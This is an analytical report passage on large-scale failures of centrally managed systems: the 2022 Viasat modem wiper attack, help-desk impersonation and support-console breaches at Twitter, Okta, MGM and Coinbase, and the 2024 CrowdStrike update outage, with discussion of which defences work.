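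Falco doubted that the floods had happened as Viasat described them. He told Valentino that there was no empirical evidence for Viasat's account, and that a wiped modem could not send anything. The second point is true but weak, because the modems that sent the traffic may not have been the ones the attackers wiped. The lack of independent evidence is a stronger objection. Viasat gave far more detail in 2023, after Falco criticized its account, but nearly everything known about the floods still comes from the company.

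### Management command or software update?

Viasat and outside researchers disagreed at first about how the attackers had damaged the modems. In its statement of 30 March 2022, Viasat said the attackers had run "legitimate, targeted management commands" on a large number of modems at the same time. It had found no tampering with the modems' software images and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update processes.

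Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen responded the next day that legitimate commands were unlikely to do so much harm. They had found AcidRain on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, where someone in Italy had uploaded it on 15 March. They proposed that the attackers had used the management system to push a wiper to the modems. Viasat replied that this was consistent with its account, since a legitimate command had run the destructive program. It still maintained that nobody had used the update processes, according to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*.

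The Record reports that in August 2023 Colaluca said the last server the intruders reached delivered software updates to the modems. This appears to contradict the earlier denial. Slowik calls it a server for transferring files to modems, but he also writes that the attackers compromised the update mechanism.

Santamarta's research suggests how all these descriptions could be true. He obtained two modems of the affected type, one wiped and one working, and analyzed the working one's software in *VIASAT incident*, a post on his blog Reversemode. The modem could check the signature on a full software update, depending on how the operator had configured it. But the management server could also install and run a single program through a separate function that did not require a signature. He thought the modems used TR-069, the standard whose port the Mirai attackers had targeted on home routers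 in 2016.

Santamarta did not claim to know whether the attackers used a function of this kind. If they did, they bypassed the update process itself but sent the wiper from a server that normally delivered software. Viasat's denial would then be accurate but narrow, because the attackers still used an update channel in the ordinary sense. They sent new software to the modems through the operator's own system, and the modems ran it. Checking signatures on full updates could not have stopped them if a second, unchecked way of installing programs remained open.

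### What nobody has explained about the login

The first step of the attack is still the least understood. Viasat initially blamed a misconfigured VPN. By 2023, it said the intruder had logged in with a working credential. The misconfiguration may have been the lack of a second login factor. Slowik gives single-factor VPN login as an example of a weakness that can expose such a control centre, and Via Satellite (2023) quotes an industry speaker who asked where the access controls and multi-factor authentication had been.

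Colaluca said Viasat did not know how the attackers had obtained the credential. They had not used a default password or a previously unknown flaw in the VPN, and the company had considered whether an insider had helped. This does not rule out a flaw that was already known. Santamarta had suggested in 2022 that attackers might have collected valid passwords earlier, when criminals were exploiting published flaws in VPN equipment of the type he believed Skylogic used. The password could also have come from one of the many partners and distributors that needed some access to the network.

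Assessments of the attackers' skill have changed as more details have appeared. In March 2022, CyberScoop quoted Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, as calling the attack much less sophisticated than expected. Colaluca later partly agreed. He thought the attackers knew a great deal about how the network worked, and the floods support this. But he said that in places they had just used tools they found on the network, and that better basic security could probably have prevented that part of the attack. The simple part appears to have included the wiper, which did the lasting damage.

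### Wind turbines and other third parties

The attack cut off service to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attackers could look up information about the modems before they sent the wiper, so they may have been able to select only those in Ukraine. It is unknown whether they tried to. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) think the effects outside Ukraine may have been unintentional.

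The German manufacturer Enercon lost the ability to monitor and control about 5,800 wind turbines remotely. Their combined capacity was about 11 gigawatts, according to Slowik. The turbines switched to automatic operation and kept generating electricity, although some reports describe them as malfunctioning. Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported no effect on the grid, because grid operators had other means of communication. Slowik cautions that some of the turbines may have been outside Germany, in which case the office's assessment would not cover all of them.

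Enercon was lucky that its turbines kept running when they lost contact. Turbines designed to stop would have been safer in some respects, but 5,800 of them stopping within an hour could have caused a serious problem for the grid. Slowik still regards the loss of contact as unacceptable for critical infrastructure and recommends a second means of communication. He acknowledges that this would give up some of the savings that led companies to use a single satellite link.

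According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the attack also disrupted emergency services in France.

Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm relied on its service, which is understandable because the company sold through distributors. Without knowing who relied on the network, Viasat could not have estimated the consequences of losing it, even with an exact count of its modems. Engineers would usually measure the blast radius as about 40,000 devices, excluding the turbines, which took no commands from the modems' management system and had no malware on them.

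Requests for information also slowed the response. Residential customers, airlines and governments wanted to know whether the attack had reached them, and foreign security services that Colaluca had never dealt with asked for hourly updates. The NSA eventually took over communication with governments so Viasat could concentrate on its customers and partners.

### The effect on Ukraine's forces

Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT, according to Gulf Today's description of government contracts that Reuters reviewed. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people took him to mean that the attack had seriously hampered the army.

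Zhora rejected that reading in a later interview with the journalist Kim Zetter, which appears in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and could still coordinate after losing their satellite backup. Zetter checked her recording of the March press conference and found that Zhora had not specifically mentioned military communications, so his two statements do not necessarily conflict.

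Critics told Zetter that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front and that troops would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military answered that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phone networks had stayed up. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the attack may plausibly have worsened front-line communications, but that nobody has confirmed it.

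Zhora's later account is probably right about the armed forces as a whole. It is more detailed than his first statement, and Kerttunen and colleagues also judge that the military effect was limited. Individual units may have been affected much more severely that morning. Ukraine also had reason to play down any damage, since a frank answer would have shown Russia how well the attack had worked.

Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and Musk's company SpaceX quickly provided replacement equipment and internet access through its Starlink satellites. Ukrainian authorities restored satellite and internet connections within two days, according to Kerttunen and colleagues. If Russia wanted to deprive Ukraine of satellite internet, it succeeded only briefly, and Ukraine ended up with a better service.

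### Blaming Russia, and rebuilding

On 10 May 2022, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was almost certainly responsible. Their statements did not name a particular unit. Ukrainian government sources have linked AcidRain to Sandworm, a GRU group, according to MITRE's *AcidRain* (2024).

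The technical evidence against Sandworm is suggestive. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen found that AcidRain resembled part of VPNFilter, router malware that US agencies attribute to the group. They had only medium confidence in the connection and noted that AcidRain was more crudely written. Slowik, with two more years of evidence, attributes AcidRain to Sandworm, which he also links to NotPetya. He thinks there is too little evidence to tie the floods to any specific group.

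The NSA spent months attributing the attack. Kristina Walter, who spoke alongside Colaluca at Black Hat, said that sanctions announced that week had resulted from that work, although governments did not formally connect them to the attack. She also said that the NSA had expected Russia to target defence contractors, not a satellite internet provider.

Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure, much of which it built from scratch. Attackers were still trying to disrupt the network in 2023, including through the radio link between the satellite and its ground stations, and Colaluca expected them to keep trying. The company has published few details of its new defences, so outsiders cannot tell whether one stolen login could still lead to every modem. Most measures for isolating management systems aim to prevent this, as Santamarta advised.

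Researchers found a new version of AcidRain, called AcidPour, in March 2024. AcidRain ran only on one family of processors, common in modems and routers. AcidPour runs on x86 Linux computers and embedded devices, and it can erase more kinds of storage, including the networked drives where organizations keep shared files. Samples appeared around the time a group calling itself Solntsepek claimed to have disrupted Ukrainian internet providers. Slowik notes that nobody has confirmed AcidPour's use in an attack. Still, its existence supports the suggestion that AcidRain's makers wanted a tool they could reuse.

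### The American routers of October 2023

A year and a half after the Viasat attack, someone disabled a larger number of home routers in the United States. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, customers of one internet provider saw a steady red light on their routers, and support staff told them they needed new ones. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, investigated after seeing complaints online.

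The Hacker News (2024) and many other outlets reported that the attack had destroyed more than 600,000 routers, which was Black Lotus Labs' original estimate. The company revised its report a week after publishing it. Black Lotus Labs' *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024) now refers to hundreds of thousands of affected routers, mainly ones made by ActionTec. The provider may itself have taken other models offline to limit the damage.

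Internet scans showed that 49% of the provider's modems had disappeared. About 179,000 addresses with ActionTec devices vanished between 27 and 28 October. That is around four times the loss on KA-SAT, and it may be an undercount, because customers had begun reporting failures on 25 October and scans detect only devices that are visible from outside. The true total is probably between 179,000 and 600,000.

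The attackers used Chalubo, malware that was already available to other criminals and had infected routers around the world. It could download and run other programs, and Black Lotus Labs suspects the attackers used it to fetch one that corrupted the routers' built-in software. The researchers never recovered that program. They are confident the destruction was deliberate but found no link to a known state group. Unlike the KA-SAT modems, the routers were beyond repair. Many of the provider's customers lived in rural areas, where losing a connection could cut off access to emergency services or medical care by video.

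Nobody has explained how the attackers got in. Black Lotus Labs found no published flaw in the two main models and suspected either weak passwords or an administrative page open to the internet. If so, the attackers may have taken over the routers one at a time, as Mirai's operators tried to do in Germany. It is harder to explain why only one provider's routers were hit, because a flaw in a router model usually affects every company that supplies it. The provider may have given all its routers the same weak setting, or the attackers may have chosen to target only its customers. They could also have entered the provider's management system, as in the KA-SAT attack, but no published evidence shows that they did.

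## Deceiving staff to reach admin and support consoles, 2020–2026

Viasat never found out how intruders obtained the credential they used to enter its network. In several other attacks, investigators learned how the intruders got in, and often an employee had given a login to a caller or reset one for an impostor. An attacker who can trick staff this way doesn't need a software flaw like the one in Kaseya's VSA.

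Attackers who deceive staff target support consoles because these tools are designed to help people get past ordinary login checks. Depending on the vendor, support staff can reset a customer's password, remove the second login factor, view the customer's data, or enter the account as the customer, which vendors call impersonation. An organization's own IT help desk has similar powers over colleagues' accounts, usually through a restricted role in the admin console.

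Support staff also have to help people who cannot log in. An employee who has lost a phone fails the second-factor check, as an impostor would, so the support agent has to rely on weaker evidence, such as an employee number or date of birth, which criminals may have from an earlier data breach. A real employee who is turned away complains immediately, but a reset for an impostor seems like a normal support request until somebody discovers the deception.

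Even a careful help desk can fail if an attacker keeps calling. As an invented example, suppose agents wrongly accept 1% of impostors. An attacker who makes 100 independent calls then has about a 63% chance of at least one reset (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a manager must also approve each reset, and wrongly approves 5% of the impostor requests that agents accept, the chance falls to 0.05% per call and about 5% over 100 calls. In practice, these decisions are not independent. Staff may notice a run of similar requests, but a story that convinces the agent may also convince the manager.

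### Twitter, 2020: callers who posed as the help desk

On 15 July 2020, a 17-year-old and his accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and others, and used them to ask the public for bitcoin. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) investigated, partly because the victims included cryptocurrency firms it regulates.

The hackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT help desk, responding to a VPN problem, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The story was believable because many employees were working from home during the pandemic and did have trouble with the VPN. The hackers directed them to a fake Twitter login page, then entered the stolen passwords on the real one. This triggered a second-factor request, which some employees approved.

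The attackers first deceived employees who could not change customers' accounts. They used those employees' logins to learn about Twitter's internal tools and then targeted staff who had access to those tools, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in its summary of the findings. They compromised 130 accounts and stole more than $118,000 in bitcoin, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Is NYDFS Targeting Social Media for Its Next Round of Cyber Regulations?* (2020).

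Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* relays DFS's criticism that Twitter had weak access controls and no chief information security officer at the time of the attack. Reuters reported that more than a thousand employees and contractors could use the account tools earlier that year. The attackers therefore had many possible targets and needed to deceive only a few. Twitter restricted access to the tools after the attack and later required all employees to log in with hardware keys.

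### Callers who posed as employees

By 2023, attackers were taking the opposite approach, phoning help desks and pretending to be employees. Several of their targets used Okta, a service that lets an organization's staff sign in to many applications with one account. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that callers persuaded help desks at American customers to reset every second factor on the accounts of Super Administrators, who have the highest level of access to a customer's Okta system. The callers already had the passwords or could manipulate the system that checked them, so the second factor was the main remaining obstacle. The security reporter Waldman writes that they compromised four customers, and that Okta described the caller as confident and clearly spoken, with a North American accent.

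The attackers used these accounts to give other accounts more rights and to reset other administrators' second factors, and in some cases they removed the second-factor requirement. They also connected their own login system to the victim's tenant, a feature Okta offers so that, for example, two merging companies can share applications. They used this connection to sign in to applications as other employees. A help desk agent who reset one account could therefore expose almost everyone in the organization.

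Expel's *Okta cross-tenant impersonation* links the same method to the ransomware attack on the casino company MGM Resorts in September 2023. The ransomware group ALPHV claimed to have obtained the highest administrator rights in MGM's Okta and Microsoft tenants, and to have encrypted more than 100 of the servers that ran its virtual machines. These details come from criminals, as does the widely repeated story that one ten-minute phone call got them in. But slot machines, digital room keys and booking systems did fail, and disruption lasted around ten days. MGM caused some of the disruption by shutting down systems to contain the attack. In October, it told investors to expect about $100 million less in earnings.

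The bleach maker Clorox had suffered an attack a month earlier that disrupted production and deliveries. In July 2025, it sued Cognizant, the IT contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million, alleging that Cognizant's staff gave a caller new credentials without checking who he was. Cognizant replied that it had provided only a narrow help-desk service and that Clorox's own security was inadequate. Even if Clorox is right about the calls, it is fair to ask why a reset for one employee could lead to so much damage.

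In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman later told Parliament that they had used sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for almost seven weeks and estimated that the attack cost it about £300 million in operating profit.

Researchers have linked both the MGM and Marks & Spencer attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking criminals who often work with ransomware groups. Their fluent English helps them pass as colleagues when they call a help desk. CISA and the FBI warned about the group in November 2023, and updated the warning in July 2025 with agencies from Canada, Australia and Britain. The agencies described callers who pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and move second factors to devices the callers control. They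 recommended phishing-resistant login methods and offline backups.

Measured rates are less informative than the individual cases. CrowdStrike counted 442% more voice phishing in the second half of 2024 than in the first, but a percentage increase does not show how common the calls were. Incident responders at Palo Alto Networks found that 36% of their cases in the year to May 2025 began with social engineering, which also includes fake websites and misleading search results. Both companies sell security services and counted only the attacks they saw, and neither figure measures how often impostors deceive help desks. The Storm-2949 campaign showed that social engineering still worked in 2026.

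### Contractors and bribes

Many vendors hire outside firms to answer support requests, so a customer may not know who employs the person at the console. Okta, for example, used contract staff from Sitel. On 20 January 2022, someone tried to add a new login method to a Sitel support engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the second-factor request, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after its first alert, according to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March.

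The intruders had also gained remote control of an engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta. This gave them access to SuperUser, the support console that Okta's engineers used for most tasks. The console could not create or delete users or download customers' databases. Okta first estimated that the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, because Sitel staff had opened that many customers' tenants during the five days the intruders were in Sitel's network.

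The final findings that Okta (2022) published in April were much less serious. The intruders had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and had opened two customers' tenants. They had not managed to change settings, reset passwords or second factors, or impersonate a customer. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the console's limits, since 25 minutes is also a short time to learn an unfamiliar tool.

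Okta only learned how far the intruders had got after LAPSUS$, the group responsible, published screenshots on 22 March. Okta had received a summary of the investigation from Sitel five days earlier and admitted it should have acted faster. It ended its relationship with Sitel, took over management of the devices contractors used for support, and reduced what engineers could see in the console.

Criminals bribed support agents at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase instead of deceiving them. The company, quoted in The Record, said the criminals used cash offers to convince a small group of overseas agents to copy customer data. The bribery began in December 2024, and the criminals obtained the details of more than 69,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2025, they demanded $20 million not to publish the data. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information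 leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

The criminals could afford generous bribes. The agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer White. The ransom demand works out at:

$20,000,000 ÷ 69,000 ≈ $290 per customer

At that price, the details of 18 customers were worth more than an agent's annual pay. An agent could copy that many records in a day, and it would look much like ordinary work. White notes that Coinbase told regulators it had been dealing with the problem for months before the ransom demand.

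The agents could not take customers' money themselves because their console access was restricted and, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), no passwords, private keys or funds were exposed. The criminals instead used the stolen data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to transfer their cryptocurrency. Coinbase agreed to reimburse those customers and estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer whose data the criminals obtained.

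Coinbase cut ties with the agents involved, some of whom worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs. It also added identity checks for large withdrawals from affected accounts, opened a support centre in the United States and spent more on detecting dishonest insiders, according to TechRepublic's *‘Expect Imposters’ Coinbase Tells Customers Whose Information Was Exposed in Data Breach*. The withdrawal checks probably help affected customers most, because they still work after the data has been stolen. Police in India had arrested one former agent by December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

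### Consoles reached without deceiving anyone

The intruders who attacked Verkada, BeyondTrust and, in 2023, Okta's support system exploited technical flaws or used stolen credentials, so better training for support staff would not have prevented these attacks.

Verkada sells security cameras whose feeds customers watch through its web platform, Command. On 8 March 2021, an intruder exploited a flaw in the company's support server and gained a support account with "Super Admin" rights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) attributes the flaw to a mistake during a scheduled server update. Verkada's staff could open customers' camera feeds to provide technical support, so the intruder could access more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prison cells.

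The intruder could have viewed 150,000 cameras. Verkada's investigation found that the intruder had accessed thousands and watched some for more than 90 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports the company as saying that these belonged to 97 customers, less than 1% of its more than 12,000. The share was low because of what the intruder chose to view, not because the account limited access.

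Verkada learned of the intrusion only when a journalist asked for comment, after the intruder had contacted the media. Weeks earlier, consultants had warned it about weaknesses in its administrator rights and security monitoring. The company later required two-factor login for support staff and gave customers more information about who had accessed their systems. In 2024, it agreed to pay $2.95 million and adopt further security measures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The case also covered unlawful marketing emails, and the Federal Trade Commission described the payment as a penalty for those emails, so the amount is a poor guide to what a company might be fined for an unsafe support console.

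In Okta's second breach, an intruder used the login for an account in its customer support system to open files belonging to 134 customers from 28 September to 17 October 2023. An employee who was signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop had saved the login in the browser, apparently by accident. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's security chief (Bradbury, 2023), names a compromise of the employee's Google account or personal device as the most likely way the login leaked.

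Some of these files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent to Okta for troubleshooting. Such a recording can contain a session token, which proves to a website that the browser has already logged in. Anyone who copies the token can continue the session without a password or second factor. The intruder hijacked sessions at five customers this way. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the tokens allowed changes such as adding authorized users, and that Okta later admitted the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. Many of those people were probably administrators, so the list would have been useful to anyone planning to call a help desk.

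The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta initially suspected that 1Password itself had fallen for malware or phishing. Investigators missed the intruder's downloads because the intruder had opened the files through a different page from the one they were checking, and the system recorded this as a different type of event. Okta found the downloads only after another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied an address the intruder had used. It disabled the account 18 days after 1Password's report. Okta also blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops and introduced an option that makes administrators log in again if their network changes.

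BeyondTrust, which runs a remote-support service that lets technicians see and control users' computers, was itself breached in December 2024. According to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), an attacker exploited a flaw in another company's application to enter one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts, found a key there, and used it to reach the separate account that ran the service. Separating the accounts therefore gave little protection. The key let the attacker reset passwords for 17 customers.

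One of those customers was the US Treasury. In its letter to the Senate, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) said the attacker had used the key to override the service's security, enter employees' workstations remotely and read unclassified documents. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Bloomberg later reported that the attackers had entered more than 400 computers and accessed over 3,000 files, according to Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's*. BeyondTrust cancelled the key and moved affected customers to new copies of the service. The attackers did not have to deceive a technician, and none was in a position to refuse them access.

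### Theft and disabling

The attacks on MGM, Clorox and Marks & Spencer stopped much of the companies' work. In the other cases, the attackers took information or money, or used accounts to deceive other people. The attackers' choice of target partly explains the difference. Support consoles show a lot about customers, which is useful to thieves and spies, but an attacker who wants to stop a company generally needs its admin console or servers.

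Some of the thieves could still have done serious damage. Verkada's intruder ran commands directly on customers' cameras. The complaint does not specify what the commands did, but someone with that ability could probably have disabled the cameras, perhaps by deleting their software, as the KA-SAT attackers did with modems. The intruder could reach more than three times as many devices as those attackers wiped. With its cameras disabled, a hospital or prison would have kept operating but lost video of parts of its building.

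The Treasury's intruder could presumably have deleted files or installed a wiper on the workstations it controlled, but it would have had to prepare this for hundreds of machines. At Okta in 2023, one stolen administrator session might have locked a company's entire workforce out of its applications, because administrators can suspend users. That would have destroyed no data, and the company could have reversed it after regaining control of an administrator account. SuperUser, the console in the 2022 attack, had no function to delete users, and Coinbase's agents seem to have had access only to information.

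Twitter's attackers could have locked many people out of their accounts. Twitter itself silenced more users than they did, because it stopped most verified accounts from posting for several hours while it tried to regain control. As a result, one office of the US National Weather Service could not tweet a tornado warning. Twitter limited the harm by shutting out people the attackers had not touched, as Kaseya did when it was attacked a year later.

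Most of these attackers had no reason to disable anything. A spy loses access when the computers stop working, and a thief can make money from customer data without shutting the company down. The small number of disabling attacks is therefore weak evidence that the consoles would withstand one. In March 2026, intruders at Stryker used a hijacked administrator account to quickly erase company devices.

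### Which remedies work

The best evidence is for hardware login keys, small devices that sign a request from the website the user is visiting. The signature is valid only for that website's address, so a fake page cannot collect one that works on the real site. In a year-long study published in 2019, Google and university researchers found that codes sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted attacks on accounts, prompts on a phone blocked 90%, and no users who relied only on hardware keys fell victim.

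In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar text messages with links to fake login pages to employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. They got into Twilio's systems and reached the data of 209 customers. Three Cloudflare employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the company required hardware keys. The companies differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the keys clearly stopped logins that passwords alone would have allowed. Hardware keys would probably have stopped Twitter's attackers at the login page too.

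A hardware key offers little protection if the help desk can remove it for a caller, which is the kind of reset requested by the callers in Okta's 2023 warning. A key also doesn't stop a bribed support agent, who has a valid login, or an intruder with a stolen session token, who doesn't need one. The network check that Okta introduced protects better against stolen tokens.

Help desks can call employees back on a number they already have, as the company that runs Britain's smart meter network does before it accepts unusual limits. This stops a caller who only knows personal details, but not one who has taken over the employee's phone number, which Scattered Spider's members have often done. Okta also recommends checking faces and, according to Waldman, having a line manager approve resets. Video checks are becoming less reliable. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after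 an employee joined a video call with convincing fakes of colleagues. Meeting in person is much harder to fake, but a company with remote staff may have nobody nearby to do the check. There seems to be no published trial comparing how many impostors each method stops, so the case for these methods rests mainly on how the known attacks worked.

Vendors can also require customers' permission before support staff enter their accounts. Microsoft sells a feature called Customer Lockbox, which makes its engineers wait for a customer's approval before opening that customer's content. Customers who have not asked for help have good reason to refuse, so a bribed engineer, or an attacker using an engineer's account, could not quietly browse thousands of accounts. This control would have suited Verkada, whose staff could open cameras without asking. It would not help if the attacker had already deceived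 the customer's own help desk and could approve the request. The key stolen from BeyondTrust might also have bypassed a consent screen, as it did the other checks.

Of these measures, only removing dangerous functions from the console still works when the agent is dishonest or completely deceived. Okta advises customers to give help desk staff roles that exclude highly privileged administrators. An agent could then still help an accountant who had lost a phone, but could not reset a Super Administrator's account, however convincing the caller. Coinbase's experience supports this approach, since months of bribery did not give the criminals direct control of customers' funds.

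Someone still has to help an administrator who really is locked out. Okta suggests requiring two people to authorize temporary access to powerful roles, a form of multi-admin approval. A company could assign these rare cases to a few senior staff and require an in-person check before restoring access. The delay would usually be just a nuisance, but it would be a serious problem during an attack, when the locked-out administrator may be the person trying to stop it. A spare hardware key in a safe would let that administrator back in without a help-desk reset.

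## The CrowdStrike outage, 2024: a faulty central update without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had made a mistake in a routine file and sent it to customers around the world through its own update channel. No intruder or deceived employee was involved. The 2022 attack on Viasat's network disabled at most 45,000 modems, so CrowdStrike's mistake stopped almost 190 times as many devices.

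The outage is probably the best available measurement of how far one central update spreads when nothing limits it. It is a less exact guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker would first have had to break into CrowdStrike, but would not then have withdrawn the file after 78 minutes, as the company did. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us".

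### A list with one value too few

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which monitors each computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can close and restart an ordinary program that fails, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies accept this risk because kernel software can observe the entire system, starts early and is hard for an intruder to switch off.

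CrowdStrike occasionally updates the sensor's program. Between those releases, it sends small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for spotting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule CrowdStrike released had a wildcard for the 21st input, which matched any value, so the sensor never had to look one up. The company's tests also used a wildcard there.

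On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. The program that checked new rules assumed that all 21 inputs would be available, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, the sensor had a list of only 20 inputs. It read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and Windows crashed. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented this, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

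CrowdStrike acknowledged that it had trusted the new rules partly because four earlier releases of the same type of rule had caused no trouble. Those releases were poor evidence, because none had used the faulty part.

### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ran each version on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

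Rapid Response Content skipped these stages. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that the company had not treated it as code because it contained only configuration information. But a configuration rule that made kernel software read the wrong memory could do as much damage as bad code. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 Rapid Response Content updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session, according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

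The same distinction weakened two other safeguards. Microsoft had tested and signed CrowdStrike's kernel driver, according to SecurityWeek, but the crash came from content the driver received afterwards. Customers who deliberately ran an older sensor version also received the new rules if that version dated from February or later. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging that the file had reached its computers even though Delta had turned off automatic updates.

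CrowdStrike could have learned from a competitor. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from Symantec had crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in increments, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to automatically restore a computer to a working state.

### 78 minutes online, ten days of repairs

The faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout those 78 minutes escaped. It was just after midnight in New York, so the same mistake during American office hours might have stopped many more machines. Even so, the average rate was:

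8,500,000 ÷ 78 ≈ 109,000 computers a minute

The total comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft did not explain there how it reached the figure. The crash reports it received covered just over 2 million computers, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*, but only some customers share such reports.

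Computers that had not yet received the file were safe from it once CrowdStrike withdrew it, but many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, because the sensor loaded the same file. Some stayed up just long enough to download the replacement, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a wired connection because it would connect faster than wifi. Otherwise, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. An organization that kept its keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

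Remote management could not help with most of the repairs, because a management agent cannot receive commands on a computer that does not start. Representative Mike Ezell said that workers in rural Mississippi might have waited days for someone to come and fix their computers. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and Meyers said most computers came back after that. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. The computers did not have to be replaced, unlike many of Viasat's modems.

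### The cost

Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, according to PYMNTS's *Trending*. Hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. A study in *JAMA Network Open* found that at least 759 American hospitals had disrupted digital services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Patients or their carers relied directly on 239 of the 1,098 affected services.

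The most widely quoted estimate of the losses is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide cost must have been higher. Parametrix sells insurance against technology outages and published the figure just five days after the CrowdStrike outage.

Its breakdown by industry shows uneven losses. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion and banks $1.15 billion. Six airlines lost about $860 million between them, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million. The airline figure may be too low, because Delta's chief executive put his company's loss alone at $500 million.

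Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of the losses. Parametrix estimated insured losses at $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CyberCube thought this might be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, but still far smaller than the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital.

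### How many machines a staged rollout would have saved

Suppose that CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' computers, extended it to 10% an hour later, and sent it to all of them an hour after that. Assume that the 8.5 million vulnerable machines were spread evenly across these groups. The number of crashes depends on when the company stops the rollout:

- In the first hour: 8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000
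- In the second hour: 8,500,000 × 0.10 = 850,000
- After that: up to 8,500,000

If CrowdStrike had noticed the fault in the first hour and stopped there, 99% of the computers that crashed would have kept working.

The company actually took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. At that speed, the second group would have been receiving it for 18 minutes, and as many as 850,000 machines could have failed. But cancelling the next stage should be faster than preparing a replacement, and a well-designed system would stop by default unless enough computers in the first group were still reporting normally. Like the volume limits on smart meter commands, this would contain the damage without anyone having to notice the fault or understand its cause.

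The first group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected, so a trial on them would not have revealed the fault. An hour's wait would not have exposed the backdoor in SolarWinds' update either, because the backdoor stayed inactive for its first 12 days.

### Shared failure or slow patching

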